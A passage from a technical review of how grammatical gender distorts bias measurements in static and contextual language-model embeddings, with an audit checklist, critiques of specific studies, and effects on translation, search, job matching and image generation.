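Tests of newer language models often use sentences instead of word lists. One common method changes the sex of a person in a sentence and compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions. In French this can also change articles, adjectives and participles, so the sentences differ in more than the person's sex. One solution is to rephrase the sentences so that fewer words need gendered endings, as Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) describe in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a review of 106 papers. Only 36% of the 124 benchmarks in the review came with an explicit account of how their makers had handled cultural differences.

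*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing benchmark of 16 gender stereotypes to 30 European languages. Many of its sentences have two versions that differ only in a word ending. Slovak *Som emotívny* and *Som emotívna* both mean "I am emotional", but a man would say the first and a woman the second. The benchmark measures which version a language model assigns a higher probability.

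*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* criticises EuroGEST for treating grammatical and semantic gender as the same thing. It makes the same criticism of *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner et al., 2024), which studied Spanish text collections, but it doesn't test either claim.

The criticism is only partly justified for EuroGEST, because the ending of *emotívna* agrees with the speaker, who is a person, and so does indicate sex. The bigger problem is that masculine forms are more common in text, which can make them more probable whatever the sentence is about. Rowe and colleagues correct for this by comparing each stereotype's score with the average over seven male and seven female stereotypes, which cancels out any constant preference for masculine forms. If the average masculine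 score is 0.60 and sentences about being neat score 0.45, neatness leans female by 0.15.

With this kind of comparison, 13 of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across 24 models. A feminine noun elsewhere in a sentence could still make a feminine ending more probable, but this would distort the results only if the sentences for female stereotypes contained more feminine nouns than the other sentences, which is easy to check.

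The objection is more serious for studies that count masculine and feminine words in a text collection. Such a count measures grammar if it includes nouns like *mesa* ("table"), but not if it includes only words for people.

### A checklist for an audit

1. Look up the gender of every word in a dictionary. The notes to the French word list of Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan have the two genders of *physique* the wrong way round: the science is feminine, and the word for a person's build is masculine.
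2. Give both lists the same share of masculine, feminine and neuter words, with similar frequencies. If the topic makes this impossible, compare words of one gender at a time.
3. Test the anchor words before using them. In the vectors of Matthews and colleagues, "husband" leaned female in all eight languages in which it occurred. German *Junge* ("boy") also leaned female, probably because the software had removed capital letters and merged it with the adjective *junge* ("young"). French *sa* can mean "his" as well as "her", so it can't serve as an anchor at all.
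4. Report the average difference as well as the effect size, and shuffle words only within each gender in the permutation test.
5. Run a control test on masculine and feminine nouns for things, and another on a topic unrelated to gender, such as flowers and insects. Repeat both after any attempt to remove grammatical gender.
6. For job titles, score the masculine and feminine forms separately, keep the direction of the asymmetry and give the frequency of each form. Compare each occupation with the typical asymmetry in that language.
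7. In a comparison of several languages, check whether the result also holds among the languages without grammatical gender.
8. Choose the word lists and the correction before looking at the results, and don't keep adjusting them until the expected stereotype appears.

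## Gender in the vectors of contextual language models

A BERT-type model computes a new vector for *luna* ("moon") in every sentence, using the whole sentence as context. Because of how these models learn, the vector probably still reflects the word's grammatical gender as well as its meaning.

### Why gender should survive

BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and it would do worse in training if it discarded the gender of nouns. To complete the Italian sentence *la gita è stata ...* ("the trip was ...") with *lunga* and not *lungo*, it needs the gender of *gita*. If the article is hidden instead, the noun is the best clue to it. Each layer of the model recalculates every word's vector from the vectors of the words around it, so information about gender can pass between the noun and its article and adjectives.

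A noun's vector can therefore get its gender from the noun itself or from the sentence around it. The model may have learned that *gita* is feminine, and the *la* in front of it supplies the same information. For some nouns, only the sentence shows the gender. Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, give the example of the medieval Occitan word *psalmista* ("psalmist"), whose gender may be clear only from the article *lo* or *la*. To measure what the sentence contributes, they hide the noun from mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and predict the gender from the vector at its position. But their classifier also receives the noun's Latin ancestor and its Latin gender, so it still has some information about the noun.

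The artefact is harder to identify in contextual models than in static embeddings because a noun's vector can encode more gender information in one sentence than in another. In *la luna* ("the moon"), the article marks the noun as feminine, but in *el claro de luna* ("the moonlight"), *luna* has no article of its own and the nearest one is masculine. The model also produces a separate vector for the noun at each layer. Contextual models do make one problem easier, since German *Gehalt* no longer needs a single vector for both "salary" and "content".

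Changing the training text is the best remedy for static embeddings, but it is rarely practical for contextual models. They take far more compute to train, and a model trained on text with merged genders could not write correct Spanish.

### Nouns with opposite genders in BERT

The most direct evidence comes from Flint and Ivanova, who tested BERT as well as fastText on their 36 nouns with opposite genders in Spanish and German. They measured how close each noun was to adjectives that people associate with men or with women. Where a Spanish adjective has two forms, they included both so that matching endings could not determine the result.

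In fastText, nouns lay relatively closer to adjectives that matched their gender. The effect was significant in both Spanish and German, but about four times as large in Spanish. In BERT, it was again significant in Spanish, but in German it was not significant in most of the configurations tested. The paper's description of the method mentions no sentences, so BERT may have processed each word by itself. If so, the Spanish effect came from what the model had learned about the nouns, not from an article beside them.

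German articles may help to explain the weaker result. *Der* accompanies masculine subjects and feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, as in *mit der Gabel* ("with the fork"). In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied how six language models choose between such forms. They calculated a small change to a model's weights that shifts its predictions from one article towards another in one grammatical setting, then checked how the change affected its predictions in other settings.

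One such change to GermanBERT was meant to replace the genitive *der* with *die* before feminine nouns without affecting any other setting. It raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in that setting, but also by 0.66 points before masculine subjects, where *die* is wrong. The model evidently handles *der* partly as a word form, regardless of the gender it marks. The largest of the six models, a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less of this unintended effect. Drechsel and colleagues did not examine the nouns' vectors, so the link to the weaker German result is a guess.

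### A gender direction for Spanish and French

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li made the first attempt to separate grammatical from social gender in contextual vectors. They looked for a grammatical gender direction using about 6,000 nouns for things in each of two languages, Spanish and French. They took the vectors from the final layer of four models: BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both.

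Each noun appeared in ten short template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. In the templates, a text mentions or describes the thing, with articles and endings adjusted to the noun. Xiao and Li expected the templates to give a purer direction, because masculine and feminine nouns would then differ in grammar but not in topic.

They estimated the direction in three ways. Two are familiar from static embeddings: the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors, and the normal vector of a support vector machine. The third, linear discriminant analysis, starts from the difference between the averages but gives less weight to directions in which nouns of the same gender vary widely. If δ is the difference between the averages and Σ_w is the covariance of the nouns within each gender, its direction is

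$$d\propto\Sigma_w^{-1}\,\delta$$

After projecting the direction out of every vector, they calculated two scores. The noun score *R* is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that has disappeared, tested on nouns that had played no part in finding the direction. The occupation score *P* is the share of the gap that remains between 100 pairs of job titles, such as *actor* and *actriz* ("actress"). If *G* is a gap before the projection and *G*′ the same gap afterwards, then

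$$R=1-\frac{G'_{\text{noun}}}{G_{\text{noun}}},\qquad P=\frac{G'_{\text{occ}}}{G_{\text{occ}}},\qquad T=\frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

The trade-off *T* is high only if both scores are high. Averaged over all languages, models and types of sentence, the results were:

| Estimator | Noun score | Occupation score | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
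| Discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

A small example shows why discriminant analysis removes so little. Suppose that the average masculine and feminine nouns differ by (2, 2), and that within each gender the variance is three times as large in the first coordinate as in the second. The discriminant direction is then proportional to (1, 3). Projecting it out leaves a difference of (1.2, −0.4), which is still 45% as long as the original, because the direction that best separates the genders differs from the direction between their averages. LEACE handles this better because it uses the discriminant direction to measure a noun's gender but subtracts along the difference of averages.

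### What the two scores measure

The definitions of these scores conflict. In the equations for the noun and occupation scores, Xiao and Li project a direction out of a vector and then measure the vector's cosine with that same direction, which is zero for every word. The noun score would always be 1, and the occupation score and the trade-off would always be 0, which doesn't match the reported values.

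Elsewhere they describe the noun gap as lying along a "raw semantic gender direction", one based on words for men and women. That version makes sense. If the grammatical direction is (1, 0) and the social one is (0.389, 0.921), they overlap as much as Zhou and colleagues found in static Spanish vectors. If masculine and feminine nouns differ by (1, 0), their gap along the social direction is 0.389 before the projection and 0 afterwards, so *R* is 1. If the two forms of a job title differ by (1, 2), their gap falls from 2.23 to 1.84, so *P* is 0.83. These are probably the quantities in the table, though only the published code could confirm it.

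On this reading, the difference of averages has an advantage that has little to do with language, because projecting it out makes the two averages equal in every direction. The noun score would therefore be exactly 1 on the nouns used for fitting, and it should be slightly lower on new nouns. Xiao and Li conclude from the method's success that grammatical gender is a shift between two groups of vectors rather than a boundary between them, but a score based on averages can detect only such a shift. Training a new classifier on the cleaned vectors would give a fairer test, although the theory behind LEACE also supports making the averages equal.

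The occupation score is ambiguous too. *Actriz* is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman, so removing grammatical gender perfectly should narrow the gap between *actor* and *actriz* somewhat. Removing a random direction would leave nearly all of the gap, even though it would be useless for removing grammatical gender.

### Templates or Wikipedia sentences

Xiao and Li's main conclusion is that templates give the best direction and surpass every variant based on Wikipedia. Their own results don't support this. For the difference of averages, without any weighting of the nouns, they were:

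| Language and model | Noun score, templates | Noun score, Wikipedia | Trade-off, templates | Trade-off, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| French, mBERT | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

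Templates have the higher noun score in all six rows, but by at most 0.016. On the trade-off, Xiao and Li's main measure, Wikipedia sentences score higher in three of the six rows, and the averages are 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia. Someone who already has vectors from ordinary text therefore has little reason to build templates.

The templates hold everything else constant, so the article and the endings are the most regular difference between masculine and feminine nouns. The resulting direction may therefore partly reflect which article stood beside the noun. Templates without agreeing words would show how much gender the noun carries by itself.

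Xiao and Li also tried giving less weight to nouns that leaned strongly towards words for men or women, because they regarded these nouns as contaminated by stereotypes. This usually lowered the noun score. In BETO with templates, for example, it fell from 0.980 to about 0.915. A likely reason is that grammatical gender also causes this lean, so the method gives less weight to the nouns that show the effect of grammatical gender most clearly.

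Both scores are proportions, and the paper doesn't report the size of the original gaps. A noun score of 0.98 means that the projection removed almost all of the gap, but that gap could have been large or tiny. The experiment therefore shows that a simple projection works on contextual vectors, but not how much correction they required.

### Layers and languages

Grammatical gender may be strongest shortly before the final layer. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict the gender of nouns in sentences from seven languages, using the vectors from each layer of mBERT. They measured how much the vectors reduced uncertainty about gender, compared with knowing only how common each gender is. The reduction grew through the model, peaked between layers 9 and 11 of 12, and fell slightly in the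 last.

The rise was sometimes small. In Italian, the average score was 0.82 for the lower layers and 0.88 for the upper ones. A perfect prediction would score about 0.99. Most of the information about gender is therefore already present in the lower layers, perhaps because Italian word endings are such a strong clue to gender.

They then trained a classifier on one language and tested it on another. Transfer worked best between languages with the same gender categories, such as Arabic and Italian, which both have masculine and feminine. Danish, which has common and neuter, transferred poorly even to German, a related language. Training on Arabic also helped the classifier predict gender in Beja, a north-east African language that is related to Arabic but was absent from mBERT's training text.

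Schröter and Basirat suggest that the classifiers rely on aspects of meaning that many languages share, but there are two simpler possible explanations. The classifiers may be picking up on sex, since the nouns include words for people, whose gender follows sex in most of these languages. Or mBERT may represent feminine articles and endings similarly in each language, so that a classifier trained on Italian *la* also responds to German *die*. Testing only nouns whose gender differs between the two languages would help to distinguish these explanations, because the classifier should get those nouns wrong if the transfer depends on meaning.

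Large language models seem to use a shared representation of gender across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vectors into many directions called features, only a few of which are active at once. For each language, they trained a classifier to detect gender in sentences and listed the 32 features that influenced it most. One feature appeared on the lists for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

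The features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, probably because articles, pronouns and adjectives often mark both at once. Removing a gender direction from such a model may therefore also remove some information about number. Using singular and plural nouns in the same proportions for both genders would reduce that risk.

Brinkmann and colleagues looked at whole sentences and did not separate nouns for people from nouns for things. If the shared feature is equally active for *la mesa* ("the table") and *la mujer* ("the woman"), the model could produce the artefact. Measuring the feature separately on the two kinds of noun would be a quick way to check whether it is equally active.

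### Cues about people in Dutch and German

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch on 26 million words of Dutch books. At intervals during training, they fitted a support vector machine to separate words for men from words for women. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 92% after some 20 passes through the text. One of the 768 dimensions was enough for 77% accuracy, but removing it made hardly any difference, so the gender information was spread across dimensions.

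They then built 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and checked on which side of the male-female line the job title fell. Many Dutch titles have a general form, historically masculine, and a separate female one, such as *verpleger* and *verpleegster* ("nurse"). Klein and colleagues give the share of correct answers. Converted into the share of titles on the male side, their figures are:

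| Job title | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male job, general form | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female job, general form | 40% | 40% |
| Mostly male job, female form | – | 17% |
| Mostly female job, female form | – | 3% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman had almost no effect on which side of the classifier's line the general form fell, but adding the female ending had a very large effect. The change of subject may still have moved the vectors without pushing them across the line. The scores also leave out the classifier's constant term, which could shift the line and so exaggerate the lean towards men. The model was also trained on far less text than an ordinary BERT. Even so, the word's form clearly mattered more than the subject of the sentence.

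Dutch nouns for things are not masculine or feminine in the way Spanish ones are, so the experiment can't show the artefact itself. But it suggests that a noun's ending may matter in contextual vectors, as it does in fastText, and that the rest of the sentence can't be relied on to correct the ending's effect.

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) had already met the same difficulty in German. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, they measured how strongly BERT associated names of professions with words for men and women in English and German, and concluded that their method suited English but not German. In German, it had mostly detected the feminine ending *-in*. As Klein and colleagues summarise the results, female forms with this ending were more strongly associated with women in every group of professions, including those with about equal numbers of men and women.

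### Sentence embeddings

Search engines often use sentence-embedding models, which turn a phrase or sentence into one vector. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) tested five multilingual models of this kind in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They searched a list of several thousand job titles twice, once with the masculine form of a title and once with the feminine, and compared the two rankings.

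Their overlap score is 1 for identical rankings and would average about 0.5 for two unrelated ones. With masculine titles in the list, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. Rankings with such high scores can still differ seriously at the top. For one model, the Spanish pair *abogado* and *abogada* ("lawyer") gave the lowest score. Among the first 20 results for each form, two for the masculine contained words such as "assistant" or "associate", while eight for the feminine contained such words or "intern".

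Grammar alone doesn't obviously explain why assistants ranked higher, so a stereotype, or the kinds of text in which *abogada* occurs, probably contributed. The test can't separate these influences, because a feminine job title is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman. It also doesn't show whether a search for a feminine noun such as *mesa* returns other feminine nouns.

### The missing measurement

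None of these studies repeats the pair test of Gonen and colleagues on a contextual model, a sentence-embedding model or a large language model. Mihaylov and Shtedritski examined the adjectives language models produce, not the similarity of the nouns' vectors. The size of the artefact in the models people use in 2026 is therefore unknown.

The experiment would not be difficult. A multilingual model can produce the vectors for both the Italian nouns and their English translations, which removes the differences in training method that complicated the original comparison. But if the model shares features between languages, the English baseline might not be entirely free of gender. The researcher would also have to subtract the average vector and then test several layers, as is usual with contextual vectors.

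The choice of sentences matters most. Italian *in viaggio* ("travelling") and *in gita* ("on a trip") have the same preposition and no article, so any effect of gender must come from the nouns themselves. Comparing them with *il viaggio* and *la gita* would show how much the article adds. If the article added most of the effect, users could avoid much of the problem by leaving it out when they compute a noun's vector.

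## Effects on similarity, translation and search

Removing grammatical gender from word vectors has improved most of the scores researchers checked, but usually only slightly. The larger effects reported in job matching and image generation involve words for people, where grammatical gender, sex and stereotype are hard to separate. There are plausible ways that grammatical gender could affect search and machine translation for nouns that name things, but the evidence consists of one anecdote and almost no measurements.

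### Word similarity

The standard check on an embedding compares its cosine similarities with people's ratings of the same word pairs. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. Gonen and colleagues ran this check on the vectors they had retrained without gender marking in the context words, using the word pairs in SimLex-999 and WordSim-353. Raters for SimLex-999 judged how alike two things are, while those for WordSim-353 also gave high scores to things that are related but not alike, such as a cup and coffee.

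| | Italian, before | Italian, after | German, before | German, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.356 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.548 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.553 |

All four scores rose, but chance could account for some of the gains. Gonen and colleagues give no error margins. If the similarities before and after retraining correlate at 0.95, the standard error of each gain is about 0.01 on either list. But only 529 of the 999 SimLex pairs consist of inanimate nouns, so the overall score may understate the change for those nouns.

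The lists of nearest neighbours changed more visibly. As with Italian *vaso* ("jar"), the German list for the masculine *Diamant* ("diamond") gained a noun of the other gender, *Perle* ("pearl"), and lost *Grünspan* ("verdigris"). Gonen and colleagues consider the new words better matches than the old ones, but not every list improved. The feminine *palla* ("ball") lost *biglia* and *bilia*, two feminine words for a marble or billiard ball. It gained *canestro* ("basket"), *rimbalzo* ("rebound") and *calciato* ("kicked"), which are related to ball games but aren't similar in meaning to "ball". The feminine *Welt* ("world") lost *Erde* ("earth"), also feminine and nearly a synonym. When two words with similar meanings share a gender, agreement makes their vectors more similar, so removing its effect can make them less similar.

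Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan checked whether editing finished vectors had damaged their meaning. They used analogies about families and capital cities, such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece". They also measured how well the vectors matched people's ratings of how pleasant words are, and repeated two WEAT comparisons unrelated to gender. Each cell gives the value before and after the edit:

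| Language | Analogies correct | Correlation with pleasantness | Flowers and insects | Instruments and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 62% → 62% | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.38 → 1.44 | 1.40 → 1.45 |
| German | 67% → 68% | 0.78 → 0.78 | 1.58 → 1.62 | 1.63 → 1.67 |
| Italian | 72% → 73% | 0.82 → 0.82 | 1.56 → 1.61 | 1.42 → 1.37 |
| Polish | 54% → 57% | 0.66 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 1.34 | 0.71 → 1.19 |
| Spanish | 82% → 82% | 0.81 → 0.82 | 1.67 → 1.60 | 1.08 → 1.12 |

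The edit did no obvious harm, and the vectors still distinguished "nephew" from "niece". Only Polish gained much, and it had started with the lowest score on every test. Grammatical gender alone is unlikely to explain that gain, because the edit weakened the grammatical gender association about as much in Spanish, which hardly gained. The directions removed from the Polish vectors may also have carried something else that lowered the scores.

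### Bilingual dictionaries

Bilingual dictionary induction means finding translations by comparing two embeddings, one for each language. The program starts from a list of known translations, with vectors *x*ᵢ in one language and *y*ᵢ in the other. It then looks for the rotation *W* that brings them closest together:

$$W^*=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\ \sum_i |Wx_i-y_i|^2$$

To translate a new word, the program rotates its vector and picks the nearest word in the other language. This works only if the word vectors are arranged similarly in both languages, and grammatical gender changes the arrangement in one of them. Suppose the vectors for "trip" and "journey" are 20 degrees apart in English, but those for *gita* and *viaggio* are 40 degrees apart in Italian because their genders differ. Rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, so even the best rotation leaves each Italian noun 10 degrees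 from its translation. If "holiday" is 5 degrees from the rotated *gita*, the program will pick it instead of "trip".

Gonen and colleagues tested this on the inanimate nouns in SimLex. The percentages of correct translations were:

| Direction | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian to English | 58.73 | 60.03 | 1.30 |
| English to Italian | 59.68 | 60.96 | 1.28 |
| German to English | 47.58 | 47.89 | 0.31 |
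| English to German | 50.48 | 51.76 | 1.28 |

The 529 pairs contain at most 1,058 different words, so a gain of 1.3 points is at most 14 words, and the smallest gain is about three. It is encouraging that the gains are all in the same direction, but the practical benefit is small.

Inflection as a whole seems to be a much bigger obstacle to translation than gender alone. In *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2020) treated a word's dictionary form and its inflection as separate parts of the translation problem, which improved accuracy by an average of 19% across six language pairs. Removing gender raised accuracy by 0.7% to 2.5% of its original value, although the methods and test words differ.

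Newer methods depend less on rotating static vectors. *ProMap* (El Mekki, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, 2023) prompts a pretrained multilingual model for a word's translation and also uses the model to re-rank candidates from aligned static vectors. It is an open question how much grammatical gender affects this approach.

### Machine translation

The best-known example from machine translation is a single pair of sentences that McCurdy and Serbetçi entered into the translation service Yandex. For "the table is hard", Yandex correctly gave *der Tisch*, the masculine German word for the piece of furniture. For "the table is soft", it gave *die Tabelle*, a feminine noun that means a table of figures. One possible explanation is that "soft" has feminine associations, which made the system more likely to choose the feminine noun.

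McCurdy and Serbetçi call the cause "far from certain". Few texts describe a table as soft, so the system had little evidence for either German word, and a small accidental difference could have determined its choice. A proper test would use many English nouns that have two German translations of different genders. "Key", for example, is *der Schlüssel* for a lock but *die Taste* on a keyboard. If gender affects the choice, adjectives associated with women should make the feminine translation more likely, whether or not it is the more common one.

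The analogy test of Zhou and colleagues provides better evidence for job titles, but its results also reflect how often each form occurs and what people write about women and men.

### Search and job matching

A search program that ranks results by cosine similarity could rank nouns of the same gender as the query too high. Suppose that, without any effect of gender, the feminine noun *gita* ("trip") would have a similarity of 0.50 to the masculine *viaggio* ("journey") and 0.47 to the feminine *passeggiata* ("walk"). Gonen and colleagues measured an Italian gap of 0.048 after subtracting the English one. If half of this gap raises the similarity of same-gender pairs and half lowers that of different-gender pairs, *viaggio* falls to 0.476 and *passeggiata* rises to 0.494, which places it above *viaggio*. Results whose similarities differ by more than 0.048 would keep their order.

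Short texts are the most susceptible to gender artefacts. If a program represents a page by the average of its noun vectors, the gender components of masculine and feminine nouns largely cancel out. With 100 nouns of random gender, the average gender component is typically a tenth as large as that of a single noun. Product names, tags, headings and one-word queries have too few nouns for this to happen reliably. McCurdy and Serbetçi mention search and question answering only as areas where one can imagine an effect, and no one seems to have published a test of a search engine with nouns for things.

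Job matching has been the subject of several tests, all with words for people. García-Sardiña and colleagues, who compared the rankings for masculine and feminine job titles, also measured how good each ranking was. Their score, mean average precision, is higher when relevant titles are nearer the top of the list. Averaged over their five models, the results were:

| Language | Masculine titles, masculine query | Masculine titles, feminine query | Feminine titles, masculine query | Feminine titles, feminine query |
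|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.299 |
| Spanish | 0.471 | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| French | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.335 |
| Portuguese | 0.344 | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.338 |

In Spanish, a query did better when its gender matched that of the titles in the list. This is consistent with a same-gender preference, although the models may simply have responded to matching word endings. In the other languages, masculine queries did better even when all the listed titles were feminine. García-Sardiña and colleagues corrected only the Spanish titles by hand and left the others as Google Translate produced them, so mistakes in the feminine titles could have hidden a similar pattern there.

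A model trained for the task can be much less sensitive to gender endings. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for job-matching systems, which included a test with Spanish and German job titles in both genders. The overlap between the rankings for the masculine and feminine forms ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. The two most accurate systems scored above 0.97, although neither team had taken any special step against gender bias. Learning which titles describe similar jobs may be enough to teach a model to ignore most gender endings.

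Two systems produced identical rankings for both genders. One team did this by translating every title into English, but its system was the least accurate in the competition. Translation probably didn't cause the low accuracy, because the system also came last on titles already in English, with a precision of 0.20 compared with 0.41 for the organisers' simple baseline. Translating short texts into English is therefore still worth trying.

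The following year's test shows how easily other influences can be mistaken for the effect of grammar. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) reports how systems ranked synthetic résumés in masculine and feminine versions that differed in gender-marked details such as names and job titles. Across the eleven teams and the baseline, the rankings of the two versions had an average overlap of 0.883 in Spanish and 0.888 in English. Few English job titles change with gender, so the names probably caused most of the difference between rankings, and the extra gender marking in Spanish added little.

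### Image generation

The largest reported effect is in image generators. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) chose 200 words whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype, 40 each in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. For example, French *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine, although most people picture a guard as a man. The researchers put each word into four prompts for a picture of one person, and repeated the prompts in English and Chinese. Three generators (DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux Pro 1.1) made four images per prompt, 28,800 in all. Three other models then classified the person in each image as male, female or neither, and the majority vote determined the label.

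| Words | Measure | Gendered language | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatically masculine | Share of men | 73% | 22% | 32% |
| Grammatically feminine | Share of women | 38% | 35% | 20% |

The abstract gives 28% as the English figure for feminine words, but the detailed results average 35%, which fits the difference of three percentage points reported elsewhere in the paper. Masculine wording therefore had a very large effect, while feminine wording had little effect compared with English. For DALL-E 3, the effect was reversed in German, where feminine words produced women in 25% of images, compared with 53% for their English translations.

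These figures don't measure the artefact in noun vectors, because the prompts also contain gender agreement. The French prompt for a feminine word describes the face of *une seule* ("a single") person who is *engagée au travail* ("engaged at work"), so three other words are feminine too. A generator may draw a woman because of those words rather than the noun's vector.

Some translations also changed the meaning. *Un commérage* and *der Tratsch* both refer to a piece of gossip, but English "a gossip" is a person, stereotypically a woman. Part of the rise from 22% to 73% men could come from such differences, combined with a tendency to draw men when a prompt is unclear. The Chinese results show that switching from English to another language isn't enough by itself to produce so many men. Still, anyone who writes prompts in a gendered language has reason to check whom the generator draws. Saeed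 and colleagues tested the models in April 2025, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

### Tasks that need gender

A program that writes Italian needs the gender of every noun it uses. In *il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective must agree with the word for "boy", not the nearer word for "woman". In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of agreement in an older type of language model, a recurrent network with 1,300 units. They switched off one unit at a time and found that the model relied on very few units to carry a noun's gender to a distant adjective.

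Larger models also use this information. Brinkmann and colleagues were able to change a model's translations by setting its internal features for gender, number or tense to artificially high or low values. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that current models choose, with almost perfect accuracy, the traditional German pronoun that agrees with a noun, even without context. They almost never choose newer gender-neutral pronouns such as *xier* unless the context contains one. Removing gender information from such a model would make it worse at choosing traditional pronouns.

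Understanding a sentence can also depend on gender. In *Der Löffel liegt neben der Gabel. Er ist schmutzig* ("The spoon is next to the fork. It is dirty"), the masculine pronoun *er* shows that the spoon is dirty. Without noun genders, a question-answering program could not reliably identify the dirty item. A product may therefore need gender for understanding and writing sentences, but not for ranking search results.

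### Testing an application

The most direct test is to swap near-synonyms of different genders and compare the results. SimLex is a convenient source of pairs. For each pair, the tester enters both nouns into the application and saves the first *k* results, where *k* is the number that users normally see. The overlap formula of García-Sardiña and colleagues then compares the two lists *S* and *T*:

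$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|S_{:d}\cap T_{:d}|}{d}$$

*S*:*d* means the first *d* results in list *S*. Suppose that *gita* returns A, B, C and *viaggio* returns B, A, D. The lists have different first results, but they share both of their first two and two of their first three. The overlap is the average of these proportions, (0 + 1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56.

Near-synonyms also differ in meaning, so an overlap below 1 is not enough to show an effect of gender. The tester needs a second group of pairs that people rate as equally similar but whose nouns share a gender. If same-gender pairs average 0.60 and different-gender pairs 0.50, the gap is 0.10. If the gap is 0.03 for English translations of the same pairs, which serve as a baseline, grammatical gender probably accounts for about 0.07. About 50 pairs in each group would be a reasonable minimum. If overlap has a standard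 deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.04 with groups of that size.

The developer can also count genders in the results. If 45% of the nouns in a collection are feminine but 60% of the top results for feminine queries are, the ranking may be favouring nouns that share the query's gender. In that case, less than 45% of the top results for masculine queries should be feminine. If both tests show an effect, the developer can remove gender from the vectors used for ranking, repeat the tests, and check that relevant results haven't moved down the list.
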